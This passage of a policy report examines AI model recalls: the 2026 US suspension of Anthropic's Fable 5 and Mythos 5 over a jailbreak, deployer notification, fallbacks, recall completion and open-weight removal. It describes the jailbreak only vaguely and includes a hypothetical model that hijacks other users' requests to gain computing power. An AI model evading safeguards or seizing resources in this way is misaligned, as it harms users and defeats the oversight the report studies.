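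California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover the most capable models, rely on disclosure, incident reports and fines. Neither gives a state agency a general power to order a model's recall, and no federal law passed by early December 2026 appears to create such a power either. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill described by Rep. Lieu's office, would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days. These reports would give the government better information but would not by themselves remove a model from use.

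President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026). The order created no recall power, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing power to control exports instead.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme.

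Researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

Amazon's report reached the White House within days of the launch. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the administration then demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or remove the models. Executives at other technology companies also raised concerns, according to The Decoder.

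The two sides disagree about how much chance Anthropic had to respond. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the demand came without warning and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Officials said they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. According to a second Fortune article (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to act and that the administration imposed the controls reluctantly. Both accounts could be largely true, since even several hours is little time to reproduce a jailbreak and build a defence.

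At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could export two of its models anywhere or transfer them to any "foreign person", wherever located (News Times, 2026). It also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for all users worldwide. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

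### Why a ban on foreign nationals stopped everyone

The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off US citizens in the United States. But it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the ban also covered foreign nationals in the country. For example, a German engineer in California on a temporary visa could no longer use Fable 5.

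Business customers made sorting users even harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that foreign employees could reach the models indirectly, through internal tools, autonomous agents or other software that forwards requests. Anthropic might know which company had sent a request but not which person had written it. Because criminal charges were possible, a complete shutdown was the safest way to comply.

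Greenberg Traurig warned that companies could lose service even if their own staff were all American. Companies whose software automatically adopted the newest model were especially exposed, and switching to an older model might require them to run new tests or check what they had promised customers. The firm also advised clients to look for less visible connections, such as a supplier's tool that still sent requests to Fable 5.

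People who defend computer systems also lost a tool. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter dated 14 June asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The controls also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

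### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for an approved list of organisations, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. The list contained more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also cleared the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

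The version with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. Although the dispute was about a jailbreak, this order makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the model. Limiting access to a short list of known organisations can prevent some of the misuse that a filter would otherwise need to block.

The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the department based the decision on Anthropic's commitments and on a new evaluation of diversion risk, the danger that a technology will reach people who should not have it. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes Lutnick's list of what the company had agreed to do:

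- detect and address security risks in the models
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these models and future ones
- tell the government about any malicious activity

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, although customers who used it through cloud resellers had to wait longer.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that it reported would block the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In the few cases that get through, Anthropic expects the answer to be too vague to help an attacker. This second protection matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting past the classifier, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

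The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before, but Anthropic did not publish a false-alarm rate. Even before the change, the company had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a wide margin around the dangerous ones. Anthropic believed the Amazon technique had only reached into that margin.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the original safeguards were strong overall, though they could still have had one serious flaw.

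### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government has made little of its reasoning public. Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, but he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

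In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave a fuller official account in testimony before a House committee. He declined to confirm or deny Jassy's involvement and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had carried out the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. S&P Global's report on the hearing doesn't include any of the evaluation's findings.

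Besides pointing to rival models and the lack of written evidence, Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that the flaws it revealed were minor and already known. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate any jailbreaks. It warned that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers.

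Anthropic did not object to government shutdowns in principle. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of advanced models by qualified third parties. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes one security researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a weapon.

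Others suspected retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection. The theory is also complicated by the fact that Amazon, which made the first complaint, stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. The history does not prove retaliation, but it made an order without published reasons much harder to trust.

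### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Lawyers disagreed about whether the Commerce Department had the power to do this. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a specific export. These letters are confidential and take effect at once. The department often uses them for sales of computer chips to China, but in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* a former government lawyer calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It covered every foreign national, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

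The rule the department cited seems too narrow to support such a broad order. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the rule covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter did not explain which of these uses the models would support, or why a ban aimed at them should also apply to civilians from other countries, such as a British nurse.

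A more basic difficulty is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count as a release, but Fable 5 users receive only answers to their questions, not the weights or source code. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release of the model's technology.

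The government could reply that a model's answers can reveal its technology, since a rival can collect huge numbers of them and use them to train its own model, a method called distillation. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on releases to foreign nationals inside the country exclude finished programs.

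Rozenshtein finds the government's authority at least plausible. Some individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use cyberattack tools. A ban on all access would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters could reliably stop such answers, which was in dispute. He also notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of US software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill extending them to cover remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

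Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the order as a cautious use of broad powers, in which the government stops a possibly dangerous export first and settles the technical merits later. This is reasonable in an emergency, but somebody has to settle the merits. The two sides instead negotiated Fable 5's return, and the public never got a ruling on whether the jailbreak had been dangerous.

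The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. The provider's servers are a chokepoint for a hosted model, and Anthropic was able to stop access within hours. The objection would be much stronger for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot switch off its copies.

### Evidence, reasons, appeal and return

Six days after the order, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations the department had relied on, whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and whether the department had skipped a consultation and public notice that the law may require. In July Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had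 taken place and said none was necessary.

The government had an outside report of a bypass but no record of harm. That may justify urgent action if the bypass is dangerous, but no public standard defines how dangerous it must be or who has to reproduce it. An EU authority using Article 79 would generally have to find a breach of the AI Act before ordering a recall. This requirement protects companies from weak accusations, but an evaluation followed by 15 working days could be far too slow for a jailbreak that attackers were already using. Emergency powers are useful in such a case, provided somebody independent checks the evidence soon afterwards.

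Keeping the reasons secret is easier to justify for jailbreaks than for most product defects, since a detailed explanation could teach attackers the technique. But the department could have published its standard of danger, the type of capability involved and the results of its comparison with other models without revealing the prompt. The text of the order became public only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and other developers still can't tell what would lead to a similar letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route, a threat that makes the framework less voluntary than it looks.

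An appeal would have been difficult because the export-control statute exempts the department's actions from most of the judicial review that applies to federal agencies. A company has to rely mainly on constitutional claims or argue that the department exceeded its powers. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued, arguing among other things that the order restricted protected information. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with much less to decide.

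Anthropic negotiated instead. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, and the company had its models back in less than three weeks, much sooner than most lawsuits are resolved. This worked for a company valued at $965 billion, but a developer with 20 employees might not get a meeting with the Commerce Secretary and could run out of money before a court heard its case.

Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to a third report by Fortune (2026). They did not publish a test for this. Some of Anthropic's eventual commitments, such as cooperation on the release of future models, had little to do with repairing the bypass, so people outside the talks cannot tell whether the new classifier or the wider promises persuaded officials to let Fable 5 return. If officials had published a condition,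 such as a block rate that independent testers had to confirm on variations of the technique, Anthropic would have known what to fix and its customers could have estimated how long they would need a substitute.

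## Switching a system off across many deployers

Anthropic could end access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours because customers reached both models through servers that it or a few large partners controlled. Most recalls depend on many more people. The triage company would have to work out which versions carry the fault, find every hospital that runs them, warn those hospitals, disable or replace the software, check that it is off, and later bring back a repaired version. Mistakes at one step carry over to the next, since the company can't warn a hospital it failed to find.

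### Which versions, and who runs them

A fault often affects several releases. The triage company can run stored cases through each release to see which ones rank them wrongly, and might find the fault in versions 5.0 to 5.3. Some hospitals will have pinned their software to one exact release so that it doesn't change without their consent. Pinning protects a hospital that stayed on version 4, but a hospital pinned to 5.1 still has the fault after the company ships a repaired 5.4, because it doesn't receive automatic updates.

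Fine-tuned copies are harder to trace. If a hospital group trains version 5 further on its own patient data, the resulting file has a different name and digital fingerprint, so a search for version 5 won't find it. The extra training may have removed the fault or left it intact. The company has to test the copy to find out, and it can only do that if somebody recorded which model the copy came from.

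A developer can identify its direct customers from billing records, but not those customers' own customers. O'Brien and colleagues note that the users of products built on a model are harder to identify than paying users, and that finding them may require identity checks and agreements to share data. For example, a pharmacy may buy a chatbot from a web agency that rents a model from a cloud reseller. The pharmacy may not know which model answers its customers, and the agency may treat this as a trade secret. A recall notice must therefore pass from the model's developer to the reseller, then to the agency, then to the pharmacy. If each of these three handovers takes two days and succeeds 80 percent of the time, the notice has about a 50 percent chance of reaching the pharmacy and takes six days to get there.

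Resellers can keep better lists of who uses a model by making customers opt in. GitHub, a platform for software developers, resells access to AI models through its coding assistant, Copilot. When Fable 5 launched, business customers could use it only if their administrators enabled it (GitHub, 2026). When access ended three days later, GitHub therefore probably knew which organisations had enabled the model, but not who used the products those organisations had built with it.

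A provider that hosts its model can cut off even deployers it doesn't know about by refusing all requests. Some of those deployers will get in touch when their products break, which tells the provider who they are. But an emergency department that relies on one of these products should not first learn of the recall when the product stops working.

### Notifying deployers

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to contact safety-critical customers first, as part of a system of tiered notices. For individual subscribers, a public announcement, an email and a website notice may be enough. The developer can only contact safety-critical customers first if it already knows who they are, so it has to ask customers how they use the system before anything goes wrong.

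Direct notice appears to work far better than publicity. Registria (2018), a company that helps brands register their buyers, cites figures from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission for 2013 to 2016. When companies announced a recall only by press release, 6 percent of products were corrected, compared with 50 percent when they contacted buyers by mail, phone or email. Some of this gap is probably due to price, because companies are more likely to know who bought an expensive item, and its owner has more reason to respond. But *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018), a paper by the Commission's staff, also concludes that direct notice is the most effective method.

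For the triage company, that means writing to a named person at each hospital and checking at least once a year that the person still works there. A notice in the wrong place is easy to miss. On 12 June GitHub announced the suspension of Fable 5 in an editor's note at the top of its launch announcement. Customers who had read that announcement three days earlier had little reason to open it again, though GitHub may also have used other channels.

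A useful notice lists the affected versions, the symptoms, the steps the deployer should take now, and how to confirm that they have been taken. Notices about jailbreaks need more care. O'Brien and colleagues point to coordinated disclosure, a software security practice in which affected companies receive the details before the public does. This suits a few competing developers, but details sent to 400 deployers will probably leak, so the deployers' notice should include the instructions and omit the jailbreak technique.

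### Disabling or replacing the system

When a provider disables a hosted model centrally, other companies' products may still need repairs. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident record from another platform for software developers, reports that on 13 June GitLab's chat assistant still offered Fable 5 in its menu, and everyone who selected it got an error. GitLab's engineers fixed this by removing the model from the product, and users had to choose another one by hand.

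The provider could avoid such errors by redirecting requests to a substitute, but the substitute may behave differently. If version 5 marks the most urgent patients with a 1 and its replacement marks them with a 5, a hospital display that lists the lowest numbers first would put the most urgent patients last. For safety-critical uses, it is better to return a clear error unless the deployer has already tested the substitute and agreed to it.

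Some resellers run a model on their own servers, where the provider's off switch may not work. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to require any partner that holds a model's weights to comply with the developer's decisions to restrict it. GitHub ended access to Fable 5 on the same day as Anthropic, so a reseller can act quickly. But GitHub is a large company, and the order was front-page news. A small reseller of medical-records software might not have anyone on duty at the weekend.

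To switch off software that runs on a deployer's own machines, the provider needs a remote switch and permission to use it. Some hospitals would reasonably refuse, because anyone who hacked the provider could use the switch to turn off the software in 400 emergency departments at once. A provider that disabled a copy without permission could face a claim for breach of contract, even if the software was dangerous.

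Contracts can also discourage developers from shutting down hosted software. A guarantee of 99.9 percent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, which a two-day recall would far exceed. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts include exceptions for emergencies, so that developers don't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model, and require customers to have a fallback. They leave open which common contract terms would hinder a recall.

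Offline devices, such as a tablet in an ambulance that rarely connects to a network, cannot receive a shutdown command. One solution is a licence that expires unless the device renews it, say once a week. After a recall, the provider stops renewing licences, and each copy stops working within seven days. But a tool with no fault will also stop if the ambulance cannot connect before the licence expires, so the device should warn the crew in advance and then switch to a simple paper-style checklist.

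### From user restrictions to full shutdown

Many incidents call for something milder than disabling the whole system. In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues published an early proposal for a toolkit of 20 measures in five groups. It covers only models whose developers still control access. Developers have since used measures from all five groups, though not always in response to an incident.

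| Group | Examples from the 2023 proposal | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block particular users; admit only approved ones | Mythos 5 for approved organisations |
| Frequency | Cap prompts, users or applications | Weekly usage limits on Fable 5, apparently for commercial reasons |
| Capabilities | Filter outputs; shorten the model's memory of a conversation; stop customers from retraining it | Fable 5's filters, which pass blocked requests to an older model |
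| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications; limit access to tools and the web | Anthropic's suspension of live internet access in its internal evaluations |
| Shutdown | Remove from the market; cut the power; delete the model; ban its return until an independent review | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

Developers can combine these tools, for example by capping use for everyone except emergency services. But attackers can exploit such exceptions. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat another company's filters. The company considers keeping its model available to approved customers, but shuts everyone out because the attackers could break into approved accounts.

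Someone also needs the authority to act outside working hours. In another scenario, a safeguard closes the service to all but essential users once more than 3 percent of responses are marked unsatisfactory. The night-shift security lead then shuts the model down completely while the chief executive is asleep, because the company's response plan allows it. O'Brien and colleagues also cite the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker on the line stop production. Giving more people this power makes mistaken stops more likely, so it is easier to justify for applying a temporary filter than for a full shutdown.

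Anthropic now regularly sells its strongest models only to approved users. In September, Amazon's cloud business offered Claude Fable 5.1 to all customers but limited access to Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with its full hacking and biology abilities (AWS, 2026). Anthropic has also adopted something like the permanent security team that the 2023 paper recommended. When it restored Fable 5, it announced a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and promised to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

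A developer can block a particular abuser only if it can find them. GitHub (2026) told Copilot customers in September that Fable 5.1 requires data retention by default so that Anthropic can run its safety classifiers, but that some enterprise customers can choose zero retention. Abusers at companies that choose it will be harder to trace. Developers appear to have published much less about the other half of the proposal, the contract terms and tested fallbacks that customers would need during a shutdown.

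### Four hundred deployers

Suppose that 240 of the 400 hospitals use the triage company's own servers, 120 reach the tool through resellers, and 40 run their own copies. When the company decides to disable version 5, it cuts off the 240 within an hour, and the resellers cut off their 120 after two days. The other 40 hospitals have to disable it themselves, and their median response time is 30 days.

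A deployer-day is one deployer running the faulty system for one day. To count deployer-days for the last group, we assume that response times follow an exponential distribution, which means that a hospital that hasn't acted yet has the same chance of acting each day. The average response time is then the median divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 43 days. It is longer than the median because a few hospitals take a very long time to act.

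| How the hospital gets the tool | Hospitals | Time until it is off | Deployer-days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers | 240 | 1 hour | 10 | 0.5% |
| Resellers | 120 | 2 days | 240 | 12% |
| Own copy | 40 | 43 days on average | 1,731 | 87% |

The 40 hospitals with their own copies are a tenth of the deployers but account for about 87 percent of the 1,981 deployer-days of exposure. If a faulty version 5 seriously injures two patients a day across all 400 hospitals, as before, that exposure would lead to about ten serious injuries, nearly nine of them at these 40 hospitals.

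Three days after the decision, the company could truthfully announce that 91 percent of hospitals had stopped using version 5, even though more than 80 percent of the exposure would still be to come. The last hospital would take about six months, on average, to switch off its copy.

Making the fast group faster would therefore achieve very little. Cutting off the 240 hospitals in a minute instead of an hour would save about 10 deployer-days. Getting the resellers to act as fast as the provider would save 235, halving the last group's median response time would save about 870, and requiring each copy to renew its licence every week would save about 1,600.

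The exponential assumption is probably too optimistic, because some deployers never respond to recalls. If 4 of the 40 hospitals never switched off version 5, they would add 1,460 deployer-days in the first year. But counting each hospital equally overstates the problem if the hospitals that run their own copies are small. If each saw a quarter as many patients as each of the other hospitals, their share of the exposure would fall from 87 to 63 percent.

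### What a shutdown breaks

A fallback can be accurate and still too slow. For example, a nurse might rank 20 patients an hour with the triage tool and 12 without it. If 15 patients arrive each hour, the nurse keeps up while the tool is on. Once it is off, the queue of unranked patients grows by 3 an hour, to 24 by the end of an eight-hour shift. A second nurse would solve the problem, but only if the hospital can find one at short notice.

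Other software may also depend on the tool. A bed-management program that reads its rankings could treat a missing rank as "not urgent" and assign beds to other patients. Deployers can guard against this by making connected programs raise an alarm when an expected input is missing.

Most of the public evidence on abrupt removals and outages comes from software development, where the damage is usually mild. GitLab rated the loss of Fable 5 as severity 3. Its users were present and could choose another model, which an automated process running overnight could not have done. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few organisations had come to depend on it, and the same shutdown a year later might have been far more disruptive.

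Customers normally get much longer to prepare. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would retire several models from Copilot on 1 September and suggested alternatives for each. AWS promises on its documentation page *Claude Fable 5* that the model will not reach its end of life before June 2027 and that customers will have a legacy period of at least six months. A deployer that plans around such dates may have no replacement ready if a shutdown takes effect the same evening.

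Political risk makes a shutdown harder to plan for. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported alarm among European and Canadian leaders that US rules could suddenly cut off projects in their countries. When the models returned, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described relations between Anthropic and the US administration as a "fragile truce". A hospital in Lyon may therefore want a fallback that does not depend on an American company, even if it has no complaint about the American model's safety.

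### Fallbacks, spare models and rehearsals

A spare model helps during ordinary outages. According to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026), an upstream provider's fault caused errors in Copilot for four and a half hours on 16 July. On average 1.4 percent of requests failed, with a peak of 31 percent. Users could avoid the problem by picking another model or by choosing "Auto", which lets GitHub pick one. GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) records another upstream failure two weeks later. A deployer that has built automatic switching for these outages can also use it in a recall.

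However, the spare must not share the fault. In the night-shift shutdown scenario, the company finds that its model had been hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power, and it refuses to bring back earlier models until it has checked them for the same tendency. A spare from another developer is less likely to have the same flaw, but it may rely on the same infrastructure. On 18 November 2025, a failure at the network company Cloudflare disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, so a business that used one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

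Spare capacity may also run out if everyone switches at once. For example, one provider might handle 40 percent of all requests and two rivals 30 percent each. If each rival can take on a fifth more work than usual, together they can absorb only 12 of the 40 percentage points. Hospitals and power companies would need contracts that reserve capacity for them, and they would have to pay for it even in months when they don't use it.

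A hospital's best fallback is often a simpler system. A fixed set of rules about heart rate, breathing and blood pressure ranks patients less well than a good AI tool, but it runs on any computer and staff can follow it on paper. The triage company could also remove only the rankings and keep the tool's display, so nurses still see the vital signs in one place.

Staged removal gives the provider a chance to find broken fallbacks before every deployer has to rely on them. If the triage company switched off its 240 hosted hospitals in four batches of 60, six hours apart, it would add about 90 deployer-days of exposure, or roughly half a serious injury if version 5 is at fault. This could be worth it if nobody has tested the fallback, because the first 60 hospitals might discover that the bed-management program fails without the tool. Staged removal makes no sense for a jailbreak that attackers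 are already using, since they would move to accounts in the later batches.

Rehearsals provide the same information without a real emergency. A hospital can turn the tool off for an hour on a quiet weekday, with extra staff present, and measure how fast the queue grows. The provider can send a test notice to the 40 hospitals that run their own copies and ask each to reply. If 12 haven't answered after a week, the provider knows before anyone is hurt that a real notice might not reach them, and can start by correcting their addresses. Drills also keep nurses in practice at ranking patients by hand, a skill they may lose after years with the tool.

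Switching off a system costs money, and a developer that does it early may lose customers to less careful rivals. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool large losses in a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do. The fund would need strict rules on membership and payouts, or careless developers would join and let the others pay for their losses.

### Confirming that every copy is off

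A provider that hosts its system can confirm a shutdown by checking that the servers no longer answer requests. For installed copies, it needs either an automatic status report from the software or a statement from the deployer. Even an honest statement can be wrong. For example, a hospital may remove a recalled version from its main server but overlook a copy in the training room, or accidentally restore it from a backup three months later. The provider should therefore ask again after a few months, and the software should not start if its version is on a list of recalled versions.

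When recalls of physical products rely on owners to act, many of the products remain in use. *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, analysed almost 3,300 light-vehicle recalls from 2010 to 2022. By the fifth quarterly report, more than a year after repairs became available, large manufacturers had fixed 61 percent of the vehicles. The Consumer Product Safety Commission found a similar overall rate of 65 percent for 865 cases closed between 2014 and 2016, but that figure includes products that never reached consumers. For children's products already in consumers' hands, Kids In Danger's *New KID reports show urgent improvements needed* (2024) gives a rate of only 22 percent.

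| Recalled products in the United States | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| Light vehicles from large manufacturers, 2010–2022 | 61% |
| Consumer products at every stage from maker to buyer, 2014–2016 | 65% |
| Children's products already with consumers | 22% |

AI providers should beat these figures for hosted systems, where no owner has to do anything. The figures for installed copies may be closer to those for cars. A hospital's IT department is easier to reach than a family that bought a used car, but it may need weeks of testing before it can change clinical software.

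How soon a repair becomes available seems to matter a great deal. Owners who heard within 60 days that a repair was available brought in about 80 percent of vehicles, compared with about 50 percent when it took a year. NHTSA suspects that owners lose interest after finding that no repair is available yet. But the two groups of vehicles also differed, because the delayed recalls included the huge Takata airbag campaign, which covered many old cars. Still, a provider would do well to have the replacement ready when it sends the notice, or soon after.

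Completion rates can also make a recall look more complete than it is. NHTSA divides the number of repaired vehicles by the number recalled, after subtracting those that were exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable. It cannot verify the manufacturers' figures. An AI provider that used a similar formula could leave out every copy it had lost track of and report 100 percent. The provider would be more honest if it reported the number of known copies, the number confirmed to be switched off, and an estimate of the number it cannot track.

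Regulators do not always insist on reports. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined consumer-product recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020 and found that only 61 percent of companies had filed more than three quarters of their required monthly progress reports. It also criticised the Commission for relying on the correction rate alone, because people may throw a cheap product away instead of claiming a refund. Similarly, a hospital that stopped using the triage tool in April without telling the provider would look like a failure in the provider's records, even though its patients were safe.

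### Returning to service

Every deployer that removed the system has to decide whether and when to restore it. GitLab, for example, had taken Fable 5 out of its product, so the model could not return there until engineers added it back. O'Brien and colleagues want a formal process for authorising a return. It would require extensive testing, ideally involving outsiders, and set an extremely high bar for models that could cause a catastrophe.

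Access can come back unevenly, even through a single reseller. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud-computing company, reported in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that the model was working on Amazon's platform on 1 July, the day Anthropic restored its own services. But requests sent through an option that spreads traffic across regions failed with errors that Classmethod could not fully explain, including one about data-retention settings. A deployer that assumed access was fully restored could have switched off its fallback too early.

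A small trial can also miss a fault that the repair did not fix. If the triage company returns the tool to ten hospitals for a month, it will see about 30 patients who have sepsis without fever. If the fault were still there, each would have a 1 in 20 chance of serious injury, and there would be a 21 percent chance that none of them was seriously injured. With 40 hospitals, that chance falls to 0.2 percent, but more patients are at risk. The company should first run the repaired version on stored cases, which puts nobody in danger, and use the trial mainly to find problems that appear only in live use.

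Deployers also need to test the returned system, because a repair often changes behavior other than the fault. With Fable 5's new classifier, a company whose software worked well in early June might have found some of its harmless tasks going to the older model in July.

### What removing open weights achieves

In late August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open-weight system that generates long recordings of natural-sounding speech. On 5 September, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the text-to-speech code.

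Users had already set up a backup by the day before. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a copy on the hosting site Hugging Face, offers Microsoft's models and the removed code, which the studio restored from a community version. It was still online in 2026. Microsoft had published VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it, so the company had little legal basis to demand that the copies be taken down.

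The removal probably still had some effect. Casual users no longer find the text-to-speech code on Microsoft's VibeVoice page, and cautious businesses may avoid a stranger's copy because it could contain malicious changes. Microsoft also kept the page online with an explanation, so visitors learn that there was a problem. But anyone who wants to fake a voice can still find the tool in a few minutes. Removal from a hosting site therefore works better against careless use than against deliberate misuse.

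Advance notice can defeat the removal of open weights by giving users time to copy them, though it helps deployers of other systems prepare. In May 2025 the hosting site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on image models that recreate real people and gave uploaders a short time before it deleted the models. Users organised on Discord to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later found that such models were easy to locate with a public search tool, although Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content created without consent.

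Hosting sites cannot easily catch every copy. They can recognise an exact duplicate by its digital fingerprint, but a small change to the file changes the fingerprint. The rules are also difficult to write. Gorwa and Veale (2023), who studied incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, argue that models are among the hardest things for platforms to govern because they can contain harmful content and serve as open-ended tools. A model that imitates one actress has few legitimate uses, but a general speech model can also be used to read books aloud to blind people.

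Developers can prepare for a partial recall by asking people to register before they download a model. They can then send a warning to everyone on the registration list, and a hospital that receives it has strong reason to act on it. The list will not include anyone who got the model from a friend or another site.

Cloud companies offer another way to switch off large models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale use of AI takes place in big data centres, whose owners could help to identify who is running a dangerous model and shut it down. Whether they can do this depends on the model's size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes and needs a cluster of specialised chips that few people own. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 3 gigabytes and can run on an ordinary laptop, where no cloud company can switch it off.

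## What the record of automated driving shows

A robotaxi fleet is about the easiest AI system to recall. The operator usually owns the cars, knows which software each one runs and can update every car over a mobile network. Automated driving also has an unusually detailed public record of AI recalls, because the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes since 2021. Operators have repaired whole fleets within weeks. But twice since late 2025, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, has updated every affected car and its cars have still made similar mistakes afterwards.

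### From crash report to recall

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires the 106 manufacturers and operators it names to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road.

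The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash within five calendar days if the system was on during the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Operators of these systems must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved or the automated car hit something. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

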